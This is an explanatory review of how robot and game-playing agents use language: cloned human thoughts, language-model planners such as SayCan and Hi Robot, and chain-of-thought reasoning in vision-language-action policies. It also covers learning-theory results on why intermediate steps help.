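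Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people in a setting closer to an agent's. Their 64 participants played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so they had to work out the rules and the goal. The dataset contains 144 successful games, with 136,876 actions matched to speech. Liu and colleagues point out that actions alone are ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief.

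These recordings include kinds of thinking that the solver's thoughts lack. Half of the games include a rough idea, for example that an enemy follows the player's path, without saying how far behind it is. Players also explored without any particular hypothesis. They reached 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11 of them. Such demonstrations would show an agent how to abandon a wrong thought, which Hu and Clune's agent had to learn from its own errors during training. But the players did not voice every thought. Sometimes an interjection was the only sign that they had understood something, so a language model had to infer what they had understood from what they did next. Liu and colleagues used the recordings to compare people with language models, not to train an agent.

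The method in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) does not need recorded thoughts. A vision-language model describes the behaviour in each demonstration, and a second network learns to generate similar descriptions as the agent acts. The agent receives each description as a list of numbers, not as a sentence, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the underlying code is hard to recover. They also ran thought cloning and found that its performance fell by almost 40% when they removed the mission from its inputs. This drop is weak evidence about whether the thoughts help, because any agent would do worse if it had to guess its task.

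ByteDance used players' speech to train *Game-TARS* (2025), a model that plays computer games with a keyboard and mouse. Annotators said what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played, while the system recorded the screen, their inputs and their voices. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, and a language model removed noise and made the text more logically consistent. The system then moved each thought to the later action that best matched its meaning, so the human thoughts were edited to fit a pattern of thought followed by action.

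*Game-TARS* argues for recording players' speech as they play, because it is nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards what they were thinking. The model acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds but writes thoughts only at some steps, since a player's intention rarely changes that fast. Three thoughts a minute would be one for every 200 to 400 actions, compared with one about every nine steps in the BabyAI recording.

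The finished agent succeeded about twice as often in Minecraft as the best earlier model. That result does not show how much the spoken thoughts helped, because the training data also included synthetic reasoning and more than 20,000 hours of play. The training method also gave less weight to repeated actions, much as Gu and colleagues gave extra weight to changes of subgoal.

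## How do robots use a language model as their planner?

Thought cloning needs recordings of actions paired with thoughts. In 2022, roboticists at Google tried a planner that didn't need them. They had a large language model choose the robot's next step in words, and a separately trained policy carried it out. The model had already learned from many written accounts of how people fetch drinks and clean up spills. They gave it a few worked examples in its prompt, the text that a model reads before it writes, but didn't train it on the robot's experience or on recorded thoughts. Later systems also trained the planner on robot data.

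### Weighing usefulness against feasibility

A language model that has no view of the kitchen may suggest steps the robot can't take. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, limited the model to a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, scores every skill on the list:

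score = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, description)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a network that learned by trial and error to predict whether a skill will succeed from the robot's current situation. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

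Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4, while the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt and scores the list again. It repeats this with each chosen step until "done" gets the highest score.

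Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, using a wheeled robot with one arm. It planned 84% of them correctly and completed 74%. Without the value functions, it planned only 67% correctly. They helped most with instructions that depended on the current situation, such as a task that was already partly done, raising the share planned correctly from 18% to 64%. Replacing PaLM with the smaller FLAN, while keeping the same skills, lowered the share of instructions completed from 74% to 61%.

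The flat clone in this study was the robot's own cloned policy, which received the whole instruction and completed none of the 101. That result exaggerates the benefit of planning, since the clone also failed all 15 instructions that needed just one skill, such as "Let go of the coke can". It probably failed these because it had learned a fixed set of commands and did not recognise other wording. When the researchers replaced each instruction with the most similar known command, the clone completed 60% of the single-skill instructions but still none of the others. SayCan completed all of the single-skill instructions, so its language model helped to translate requests as well as to order steps.

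### A failed grasp and a second attempt

In SayCan, only the value functions took account of the robot's new situation after each step. The language model received no report of whether the step had succeeded. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added such reports to the prompt as the robot worked.

In one of the examples written for the prompt, a person asks the robot to move a sponge from the counter to the sink. The plan begins with "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The grasp fails, so the next text is "success: no" and a list of visible objects that still includes the sponge. The next step is again "pick up the sponge", which fails a second time and works on the third attempt. The robot then goes to the sink and puts the sponge down. When the system runs on a real task, a success detector supplies the success reports by comparing camera images from before and after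 each attempt, and the language model continues the text in the same way.

Repeating the step does not help if the object isn't there. In another example, the robot tries to pick up water, but the list of visible objects contains only tea, grapefruit soda and crisps, so the plan switches to the soda. The model could also respond in ways the examples did not cover. In a real run, the robot had to put two blocks in a bowl and failed to lift a purple one that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person told it about the weight, the planner wrote "find a lighter block", and the robot completed the task. People could also answer the planner's questions or change the goal halfway through, but Huang and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations, without success rates.

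They measured the effect of the other kinds of feedback in three settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Each figure for the simulated tabletop is an average over four tasks.

| Setting | No reports after the start | Success of each step | Success and visible objects | Goals reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table, familiar tasks | 41.5 | 43.5 | – | 51.5 |
| Simulated table, new tasks | 34.5 | 42.5 | – | 50.0 |
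| Real table | 20 | 40 | 90 | – |
| Real kitchen | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 | – |

On the real table, updating only the list of objects gave a 45% success rate, so the two kinds of report solved different problems. Some objects were hidden at first, and a plan made from the first image left them out. Grasps also failed, partly because the researchers had added noise to the robot's movements, and the planner did not try again without a report of whether the grasp had succeeded.

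The baseline in the kitchen was SayCan, which completed 12.5% of simple manipulation tasks and none of those that involved drawers or moving between places when people deliberately made skills fail. With both kinds of report, the robot completed 33% of the simple manipulation tasks, 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the tasks that involved moving between places.

These gains depend on accurate reports. In the kitchen, a person supplied the list of objects, and in simulation a program read the true positions of the blocks. Only the experiment on a real tabletop used automatic object recognition throughout. Despite the reports, the planner sometimes named an object that was not there. For the results in the last column of the table, the planner also wrote a short thought before each step, such as which blocks were still in the wrong place, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement.

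The simulated table experiment also tested a flat clone, trained on 20,000 demonstrations of the four familiar tasks. It completed 15% of those tasks when it ran for a fixed 15 moves and 58% when an outside signal stopped it at the right moment, compared with 51.5% for the best planner. On the four new tasks, the clone completed nothing with or without the signal, while the best planner completed half. Much of the planner's advantage on familiar tasks therefore came from stopping at the right moment. On new tasks, the language model could combine pick-and-place moves in ways that were absent from the clone's demonstrations.

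### Describing the movement itself

In these systems, designers chose the skills in advance, and the language model had no influence on how the robot performed them. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to write a much smaller step, such as "move arm forward and close gripper", and then produce the movement. The model chooses the movement based on the phrase, the task and the camera image, so "move arm left" can mean carrying a packet over a bowl in one scene and fitting a lid onto a jar in another.

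A program calculated these phrases from the recorded movement of the arm, gripper and base, so nobody had to write them. It ignored small changes, named each remaining direction and put the largest first. This produced more than 2,500 different phrases for 100,000 demonstrations.

The baseline was RT-2, the same kind of model without the phrases. On eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios or putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser, RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials and RT-2 in 25%. Each model had ten trials per task, so the gap is about twice its standard error if the trials were independent. With unfamiliar objects, after training on a smaller dataset, RT-H succeeded in 65% of trials and RT-2 in 55%. When the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, the model performed much worse than RT-H.

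Because the phrases describe the robot's movements so directly, a person can correct them while the robot works. If the gripper closes too early, the person types "move arm forward", and the robot carries out that phrase instead of its own. With these corrections, RT-H succeeded almost every time, so most of its failures had come from choosing the wrong phrase. Belkhale and colleagues then trained RT-H on 30 corrected episodes per task, changing only the examples that teach it to choose phrases, and its success rate rose from 40% to 63%. RT-2 was trained on the same number of episodes in which a person had taken over the controls, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%.

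The middle step also introduced a new type of error. RT-H sometimes closed the gripper and then kept writing "close gripper", much as the thought-cloning agent had repeated a wrong thought about a blue box. According to Belkhale and colleagues, a more detailed phrase gives the executor more information but is harder for the planner to predict.

### Working out what someone might have asked

RT-H breaks a short task into movements. Hi Robot, from the company Physical Intelligence (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), handles longer and less direct requests, such as making a vegetarian sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. Its planner reads the request and the camera images and writes a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The executor, a VLA policy called π0, receives this command instead of the request. The planner writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks.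 If the robot has picked up a bowl and the user says "that's not trash", it can put the bowl back down.

The training recordings had labels for short skills lasting one to three seconds, but no conversations. Shi and colleagues therefore gave a vision-language model the images and a skill label, and asked what a person might have said just before the robot acted. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" They then trained the planner to choose the matching skill for each invented request.

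Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. They compared it with two flat baselines, π0 alone and π0 trained on the invented requests as well. Hi Robot did better than both, though the paper shows the gaps only in charts, without stating the numbers. The second baseline is the better test, because it learned from the same requests as Hi Robot. It still tended to clear everything when asked to remove only yellowish items, and it struggled with corrections made during a task.

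One of the two measures in Hi Robot's evaluation is hard to compare across designs. An evaluator judged whether each command Hi Robot wrote matched the user's request. A flat policy writes no commands, so the evaluator had to guess from its movements what it was attempting. The other measure, the share of objects that ended up in the right place, is fairer because it works the same way for both.

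When GPT-4o, a larger model, replaced the planner and the executor stayed the same, the robot followed instructions much less accurately. GPT-4o once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". When an expert typed the commands, the executor made almost no mistakes. The remaining errors came mostly from the planner, as in thought cloning.

Shi and colleagues suggested merging the two parts into one model. π0.5, the same company's household robot, works that way. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) keeps the parts separate. A Gemini model plans in words for a VLA policy and checks whether a step has succeeded before it gives the next one. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* describes a success check like this one and a fixed timer like Hi Robot's as two ways to decide when to call the planner again. A timer is simpler, but a success check can let a step take as long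 as it needs. If the check is wrong, the robot repeats a finished step or moves on from a failed one.

### When naming the step is not enough

A planner can correctly identify an error and still have no useful command to correct it. Chen and colleagues, who built the steerable policies that accept commands at several levels of detail, describe a robot that has to pick up a screw. The planner writes "grasp the screw", but the executor does not recognise the word "screw" and picks up another object. The planner detects the mistake and tells the executor to drop the object, but when it writes "grasp the screw" again, the robot repeats the mistake.

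Their executor also accepts motions ("move left"), points in the camera image ("pick up the object at [x, y]"), and traces, which are lists of points for the gripper to follow. A command can combine these. If the executor cannot interpret the word "screw", the planner can give the screw's location in the image or direct the arm towards it.

They labelled the data automatically. Vision models found the objects and followed the gripper through each recording, and a Gemini model divided the recordings into subtasks and rewrote each one in the different styles. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and almost two million commands. During training, one of these commands, chosen at random, replaced the usual task label.

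Chen and colleagues first had a person choose the commands, with at least two seconds between changes. When the person could use every style of command, the robot succeeded almost every time. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motions worked best for tasks involving left and right. Task and subtask names were reliable for familiar steps but were not the best style in any group of tests.

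They then trained a planner to explain what the robot should do and write a command, which the executor followed for five steps. The table compares this arrangement's success rates, on some of the tasks and overall, with those of flat versions of two VLA policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations.

| Task | OpenVLA, flat | OpenVLA, with planner | π0.5, flat | π0.5, with planner |
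|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a familiar vegetable in a pot or bowl | 72 | 89 | 61 | 94 |
| Put a spoon or carrot on a plate or towel | 75 | 92 | 100 | 83 |
| Put an object on a raised target | 8 | 83 | 42 | 75 |
| Put fruit in the left or right bowl | 92 | 100 | 83 | 92 |
| Put a screw in a bowl | 33 | 83 | 17 | 83 |
| All tasks | 51 | 85 | 61 | 84 |

The largest gains were on raised targets and unfamiliar objects. On one familiar task, the flat π0.5 did better than the version with a planner. Without the written explanations, the planner with OpenVLA scored 67% overall, so about half of the 34-point gain remained. A single model that wrote its reasoning before each action, also based on OpenVLA, scored 78%. The flat policies never trained on the two million extra commands, so the gains over them may come partly from the executor's training rather than from the planner.

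A second experiment is a better test of the choice of commands. The planner was now Gemini 3.0 without further training, much as in SayCan. It received images and its own earlier commands, and could switch to another style of command if one had failed. In the comparison system, the same planner had the same history but could name only subtasks. Over ten tasks with several steps, the subtask planner completed an average of 64% of the steps. The planner with more styles completed 84% and did better on every task. A flat OpenVLA, which has no planner, completed 48%. For putting a screw on a plate, the planner with more styles scored 80%, while the planner limited to subtasks scored 30%, below the flat policy's 60%.

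The finer commands also have weaknesses. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, the robot usually also moves down towards something it could pick up, because that is what happened in the training recordings. This often helps, but if there are two objects on the left, the robot may take the wrong one. The planner also cannot fully predict what the executor will do with a command. Chen and colleagues saw the robot put an object in the right place and then, when told to continue with the next step, pick up the same object again.

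A plan that uses pixel coordinates is also only loosely a language plan. Coordinates are text, so a language model can write them easily, but "[x, y]" gives a location without identifying the object there. This helps when the executor has never learned the object's name, so some of the advantage of steerable policies comes from using coordinates instead of words.

### Planners in late 2026

Designers still disagree about what should pass between the two parts. A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, describes language as flexible but sometimes ambiguous, program code as precise but brittle, and pictures of the goal as rich in detail but computationally demanding to generate. The review finds that designers currently prefer language because it suits the vision-language models they build on.

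Several recent systems express subtasks in words and try to improve how the planner chooses them. The planner in *τ0-VLA* (2026) keeps a memory of what the robot has done, and can either issue its first proposal immediately or use more computation before deciding. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations how to move and how to track its progress in words. Planners like SayCan's, by contrast, rely on predefined skills.

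A planner can also fit its text to the executor. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), the executor predicts a video of the coming movement to help it work out how to move. The planner writes detailed subtask descriptions in the same format as the captions the executor was trained on, since detailed captions are known to improve generated video.

Other planners pass on a sketch of the path, a few key positions of the arm, or a series of points along the way. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) speeds up this kind of planning by generating each point in a single pass of the network, instead of one piece of text at a time. It also warns that a more exact plan need not have more influence, because most executors also receive the original instruction and may ignore the plan. Hi Robot's executor cannot ignore the plan and follow the user's request instead.

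## What does a robot policy gain from writing its reasoning before it acts?

RT-H wrote one short phrase before each movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a robot policy also writes out the task, a plan, which way to move next, and where the gripper and objects are. This policy succeeded 28 percentage points more often than OpenVLA, then the strongest open-weight VLA policy, when both were trained on the same demonstrations. Later experiments suggest that much of this kind of gain comes from learning to write the text, and that a robot can often keep the gain without writing anything when it acts.

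### Six fields and then a movement

A single network produces the text and the movement in one sequence. For a robot that has just picked up a carrot, the text might look like this:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, reworded | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | All the steps | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the red bowl, release it |
| Subtask | The current step and the reason for it | The robot has grasped the carrot, so it should move to the red bowl |
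| Move | The next direction and the reason for it | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper | The gripper's place in the image | Pixel coordinates |
| Objects | The objects in the scene and a box around each | Names and pixel coordinates |

Each movement takes seven tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes, and the reasoning text brings the total to about 350 per step. As in thought cloning, the design does not force the network to use this text.

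Zawalski and colleagues generated the training texts automatically, using other models to label demonstrations from Bridge V2, a dataset with more than 2.5 million time steps, over seven days. A vision-language model described each scene, a detector drew boxes around the objects, and further vision models located the gripper. As in RT-H, a program turned the arm's recorded movements into stock phrases, here from a list of 729. Gemini 1.0 then received the request, the scene description and the movement phrases, and wrote the plan, the current subtask and the reasons. The move field is therefore a rougher version of the action that the policy has to predict, and the reasons are Gemini's guesses about what the person controlling the robot was doing.

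### What the 28 points contain

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm, with the camera either in its usual place or in a new one. The tasks included unfamiliar objects, spatial relations and unfamiliar requests. The table gives success rates in percent. RT-2-X is a closed policy that has about eight times as many weights and was trained on more robot data.

| Camera | OpenVLA | RT-2-X | Plans and subtasks only | All fields |
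|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place | 44 | 47 | 48 | 66 |
| New place | 30 | 48 | 48 | 64 |

The 28 points are the average of the 22-point gain in the first row and the 34-point gain in the second. With the usual camera, plans and subtasks alone added four points, less than the standard error of the difference. Most of the gain came with the fields about movement and position. Asked to put "the edible object" in a bowl, OpenVLA and the policy that wrote only plans each succeeded in 25% of trials, and the policy with all the fields succeeded in 88%. Two of those fields are mostly coordinates, so, as with the steerable policies, part of the benefit comes from text that is only loosely language. Not every task improved. OpenVLA put a mushroom in a tall cup in 80% of trials, and the reasoning policy did so in 30%.

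The reasoning policy also had more to learn from than OpenVLA, because it trained on labels from several other models. Similarly, the flat clone in MiniRTS never saw the human instructions.

To save time, the policy in the main test kept its higher-level text for five steps before rewriting it. In 25 trials, this version succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% for one that rewrote everything at each step, so a new plan for every movement did not seem necessary. Zawalski and colleagues also trained a policy on data from many robots, with reasoning text for only one of them. It wrote sensible reasoning for the others too, but in a simulation of one of those other robots, its text contained more mistakes and it did no better than OpenVLA. People could also correct the reasoning while the robot worked.

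### Three explanations, tested separately

Chen and colleagues, who devised reasoning dropout, considered three reasons why the text might help, and trained policies to test each one.

Perhaps learning to write about a scene improves the network's representations, the features it extracts from an image. If so, the policy should benefit even if it never writes at test time. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of training on reasoning. In pre-training, the network learned to write reasoning before it learned to act. In co-training, it learned both at once but from separate examples. With reasoning dropout, it learned to write reasoning followed by an action, but some examples omitted the reasoning.

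The reasoning text might instead make learning easier by breaking it into stages. A network that reads "move left" can quickly learn which actions match those words, then gradually learn to choose actions from images alone. Researchers tested this with a method they call scaffolding, in which they put correct reasoning in the input during part of training but never trained the network to predict it.

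Third, writing may simply give the network more computation, because the network runs once for every token. For this test, the policy processed 100, 200 or 300 meaningless tokens before acting.

The simulated tests used LIBERO-90 in its standard form, with objects moved from their usual positions, and with distracting objects added as well. Nine policies each ran 13,500 episodes. The table shows success rates in percent.

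| Training | Writes at test time? | Standard tasks | Average of all three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | No | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| Full reasoning | Yes | 90.8 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Pre-training on reasoning | No | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| Co-training on reasoning | No | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Scaffolding | No | 84.1 | 70.3 |
| Meaningless tokens | Tokens only | 78.9–79.8 | 63.4–63.9 |

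On average, pre-training raised the flat policy's score by 5.4 points, scaffolding by 2.9 and co-training by 1.9, while meaningless tokens lowered it by 3.8. The standard errors are about 0.4 points. They account for the limited number of test episodes but not for differences between training runs.

Reasoning dropout gained nine points, as much as full reasoning, even though the policy writes no text before acting. It differs from scaffolding only because the network must also predict the reasoning text during training, so that prediction accounts for about six of the nine points. Yet co-training requires the same predictions and gained little. Chen and colleagues suspect that when text and actions come in separate examples, the network learns the two tasks with largely separate weights and doesn't use what it learns about the scene to choose its movements. The results with meaningless tokens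 are evidence against the idea that too little computation was limiting performance, at least for this policy, which has about a billion weights.

On a real arm, writing at test time did make a difference. In 444 trials on Bridge tasks, full reasoning succeeded 77.5% of the time, pre-training 69.4%, reasoning dropout 60.4% and the flat policy 50.5%. Full reasoning led dropout by nearly three standard errors, but it led pre-training by only about 1.4. Writing helped when the robot had to put an object on a raised target, where full reasoning succeeded in 58% of trials, pre-training in 33%, dropout in 25% and the flat policy in 8%. The dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. But when the robot had to move one object to the left or right of another, the pre-training and dropout policies succeeded every time, compared with 75% of trials for full reasoning and 63%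 for the flat policy.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to task variety. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, whereas Bridge has thousands. The reasoning for any one LIBERO-90 task hardly changes, so the network can absorb it during training.

Writing out its reasoning also made the policy roughly eight to ten times slower. On the same graphics card, it chose 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second with written reasoning and 3 to 4 without. Chen and colleagues recommend full reasoning where success matters more than speed, dropout for narrow sets of tasks, and pre-training for varied ones.

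### Acting first and explaining afterwards

If the benefit comes from training, the text need not come before the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, reversed the order, so that the policy chooses an action a and then writes an explanation m:

p(a, m | o, g) = p(a | o, g) · p(m | a, o, g)

The gain depends first on what a flat clone learns. If a policy writes its explanation after choosing an action, the explanation cannot affect that action, so any advantage over a flat clone must come from training.

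Lin and colleagues first looked at driving models that choose a direction to drive in, and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Writing before acting raised the score of the least trained model from 63.7 to 68.9, but lowered the scores of two more thoroughly trained models from 70.4 to 69.1 and from 73.5 to 72.1. They conclude that reasoning helps weak models and hinders strong ones. However, more concise and better organised reasoning brought the strongest model up to 73.9, slightly above the 73.5 it scored without text.

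The strongest model got its best score, 74.5, when it acted first. Lin and colleagues point out that this version was also trained differently, so the order at test time may not explain the whole gain. A better test compared both orders in a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two. It scored 74.0 when it acted first and 71.7 when it wrote first. A model that writes first can also be misled by mistakes in its own reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with a fixed, wrong text, the score fell from 72.1 to 11.8.

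On LIBERO-90, OpenVLA succeeded 67.1% of the time when it wrote its reasoning before acting, 69.2% when it acted first, and 62.0% without reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute the 62.0% to earlier work, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gains. All three results are well below the 82.0% that Chen and colleagues measured for a smaller flat policy on the same benchmark, so the choice of policy evidently mattered more here than the reasoning did.

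### Hiding the text from the action

Lu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *TacitVLA*. In their policies, a vision-language model writes the reasoning, and a separate action expert reads the model's internal state and produces the movement. In one version, the action expert could also read the state for the reasoning text. In TacitVLA, a mask hid that part of the state, but the two versions were otherwise trained the same way. They trained a third version without reasoning.

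| Test | No reasoning | Action reads the text | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, % of tasks | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus, % of tasks | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Simulated driving, score in % | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Pressing a button a given number of times, % of tasks | 7.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 |

LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of LIBERO's tasks in seven ways, such as starting the arm in a different position. Training on reasoning added five to six points on LIBERO-Plus, whether or not the action expert could read the text. Lu and colleagues point out that the model bases its reasoning on images and a request that the action expert already has. Reading the text can therefore give the action expert more computation but no new information, and the extra computation did not help on these tasks. The robot needed a new block of actions every 250 milliseconds. TacitVLA produced each block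 in 147 milliseconds, while the version that waited for the text took 495.

This seems to conflict with the Bridge results, where the dropout policy did worse when it didn't write its reasoning. One possible reason is that the dropout policy came to rely on the text because it learned many of its actions with the text in its context, whereas TacitVLA's action expert was never given any. The tests also differed. LIBERO-Plus varies the conditions of simulated tasks the policy has trained on, while the Bridge trials included objects new to the policy.

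The button task is an exception to the argument about information because the camera image doesn't show how many times the robot has pressed the button. The policy therefore keeps a list of the subtasks it has written and reads it before each new decision. TacitVLA still has to write these entries, but it does so while the arm is moving. The version without reasoning had no list, which explains most of its failures. Lu and colleagues did not test a plain counter in place of the sentences, so the result shows that a memory helps, but not whether writing it in words does.

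*Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) describes a policy trained with reasoning text on almost all of its data. When it runs, the policy writes no reasoning and takes about 100 milliseconds per block of actions.

### Why intermediate steps can make a task learnable

Learning theory offers one explanation of why a network might learn so much from steps it doesn't need to write. The standard example is parity, in which a learner sees a string of bits and must decide whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and the hidden positions are 1, 3, 6 and 8. Those bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "odd".

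A learner that has found three of the four positions still does no better than guessing. The missing bit is 1 half of the time, and a 1 reverses the answer, so the learner is right 50% of the time. This makes the task hard for neural networks, which learn through small changes that each reduce the error a little, because hardly any small change reduces the error here. When 16 of 32 bits count, there are about 601 million possible selections.

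Now suppose the training data also shows the intermediate results. Positions 1 and 3 together are even, positions 6 and 8 together are odd, and combining the two gives odd. Each result depends on only two earlier values. In the 32-bit case, the learner now has 15 small problems, each of which requires finding the right pair among at most 1,035.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that a simple recurrent network given the intermediate results can reach any desired accuracy in a number of training updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. It also proved that without them, ordinary gradient descent stays close to chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. In the paper's experiments, a transformer learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate results, but learned nothing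 without them in more than two million updates.

The network is trained by teacher forcing, with correct earlier steps as input, so at test time its own mistakes can cause further errors. Wies and colleagues show that its error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 15 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. They also extend the result from parity to every function computable in polynomial time, if the training data includes enough of the steps.

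Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it sees the correct steps. They also note that parity is hard only for some learning methods. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string. The final answers therefore contain enough information to identify the positions, and the intermediate results make it possible for a network to find them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar result for the parity of all the bits in a string. Its learning guarantee is much better when the steps are available.

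Seeing intermediate steps in training can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *CoT Information* (2025) studies learners that see these steps in training but are tested only on the final answer, much as people judge a robot by what it does rather than what it writes. For this setting, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps if the rule for producing each step comes from a sufficiently simple class. If the learner sees only final answers in training, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the problem.

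There is also a limit to how much the steps can save. For answers reached through M binary steps, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that

m_answers(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) · (1 + m_steps(ε/24))

where m is the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε. With ten steps and an error of 10%, the first factor is 4,000, so the limit is a loose one. But it grows in proportion to the number of steps and not exponentially. The exponential gap for parity is therefore a gap in computation, not in data.

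### From parity to picking up a carrot

The parity result suggests how reasoning text could help a robot. If a flat policy reaches for the wrong place, the training signal contains only the correct movement, and the network has to infer whether the object, the step or the direction was wrong. A label such as "the bowl is to the right" directly corrects an error in direction.

But an approximate answer is more useful in robot tasks than in parity. A policy that roughly locates a carrot gets its movements roughly right, so a flat clone can improve gradually. The one that Chen and colleagues trained reached 82% on LIBERO-90 without any reasoning. The proofs also deal with new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, whereas Zawalski and colleagues were mainly interested in new objects, requests and camera positions. Finally, adding up the errors of the steps works only if the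 input stays the same, but a robot's mistake changes its next observation.

The proofs about parity also assume that the network writes its steps at test time. Whether it could learn from the steps and then stop writing them depends on the task. A transformer processes each token with a fixed number of layers, so without writing it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a transformer's reasoning with filler reduces its accuracy to what such a limited computation can achieve, however the model was trained.

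This limit is no obstacle for parity, because a transformer can count all the 1s in parallel. Other problems are harder to do in parallel. He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine series of various kinds of elements in order. Models that learned to write the steps solved series of every length tested, but fell to chance when the steps were erased. Models trained without steps dropped to the limit as the series grew longer. On mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning of open language models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The robot policies that skip their reasoning lose much less, if anything. Choosing the next movement probably doesn't often require a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

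### Choosing text that predicts the action

The proofs assume that the steps are correct and useful. But a robot's reasoning text may be mostly about objects irrelevant to the task. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces R&B-EnCoRe, a method that uses the demonstrations to decide which text to keep.

They start with seven fields of text written by other models and drop fields at random, which produces many shorter versions. One network then learns two jobs. As a policy p, it writes a text and then chooses an action. As a proposer q, it sees the demonstrator's action and writes a text that might explain it. For each demonstration, the proposer writes several texts, and each receives the weight

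w(m) = p(m, a | o, g) / q(m | a, o, g)

The numerator is the probability that the policy would write m and then take the demonstrator's action a. The method samples one text with probability proportional to its weight, then trains a new policy on the sampled texts.

Suppose the proposer writes two texts, each with probability 0.2, and the policy would write each with probability 0.1. The policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.6 after "move towards the ketchup" and 0.2 after a list of everything on the table. The weights are 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.1, so the method keeps the first text three times out of four. It never runs the robot to see whether a text leads to success.

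On LIBERO-90, a policy trained on the selected text succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for one trained on all seven fields, 76.5% with random fields and 75.9% with no reasoning. The lead over all seven fields is small, but the selected text was half as long. The method mostly kept short statements about the subtask, the next movement and the gripper, and dropped most of the explanations and lists of objects. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also found text about movement more useful than plans on their own.

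The selection is far from perfect. To test it, Ganai and colleagues added subjective descriptions of the weather to the training text for a model that plans routes for robots. The method removed these descriptions more often than any other field, but they still appeared in about 37% of the texts it kept.

Selection made a larger difference on a real robot arm. Ganai and colleagues tested four policies that acted without writing their reasoning first, running 39 trials per policy in each group of tasks. The success rates are percentages averaged over the three tasks in each group.

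| Tasks | No reasoning | All fields | Random fields | Selected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 62 | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar target object | 44 | 36 | 54 | 74 |
| Distracting objects | 54 | 64 | 56 | 77 |

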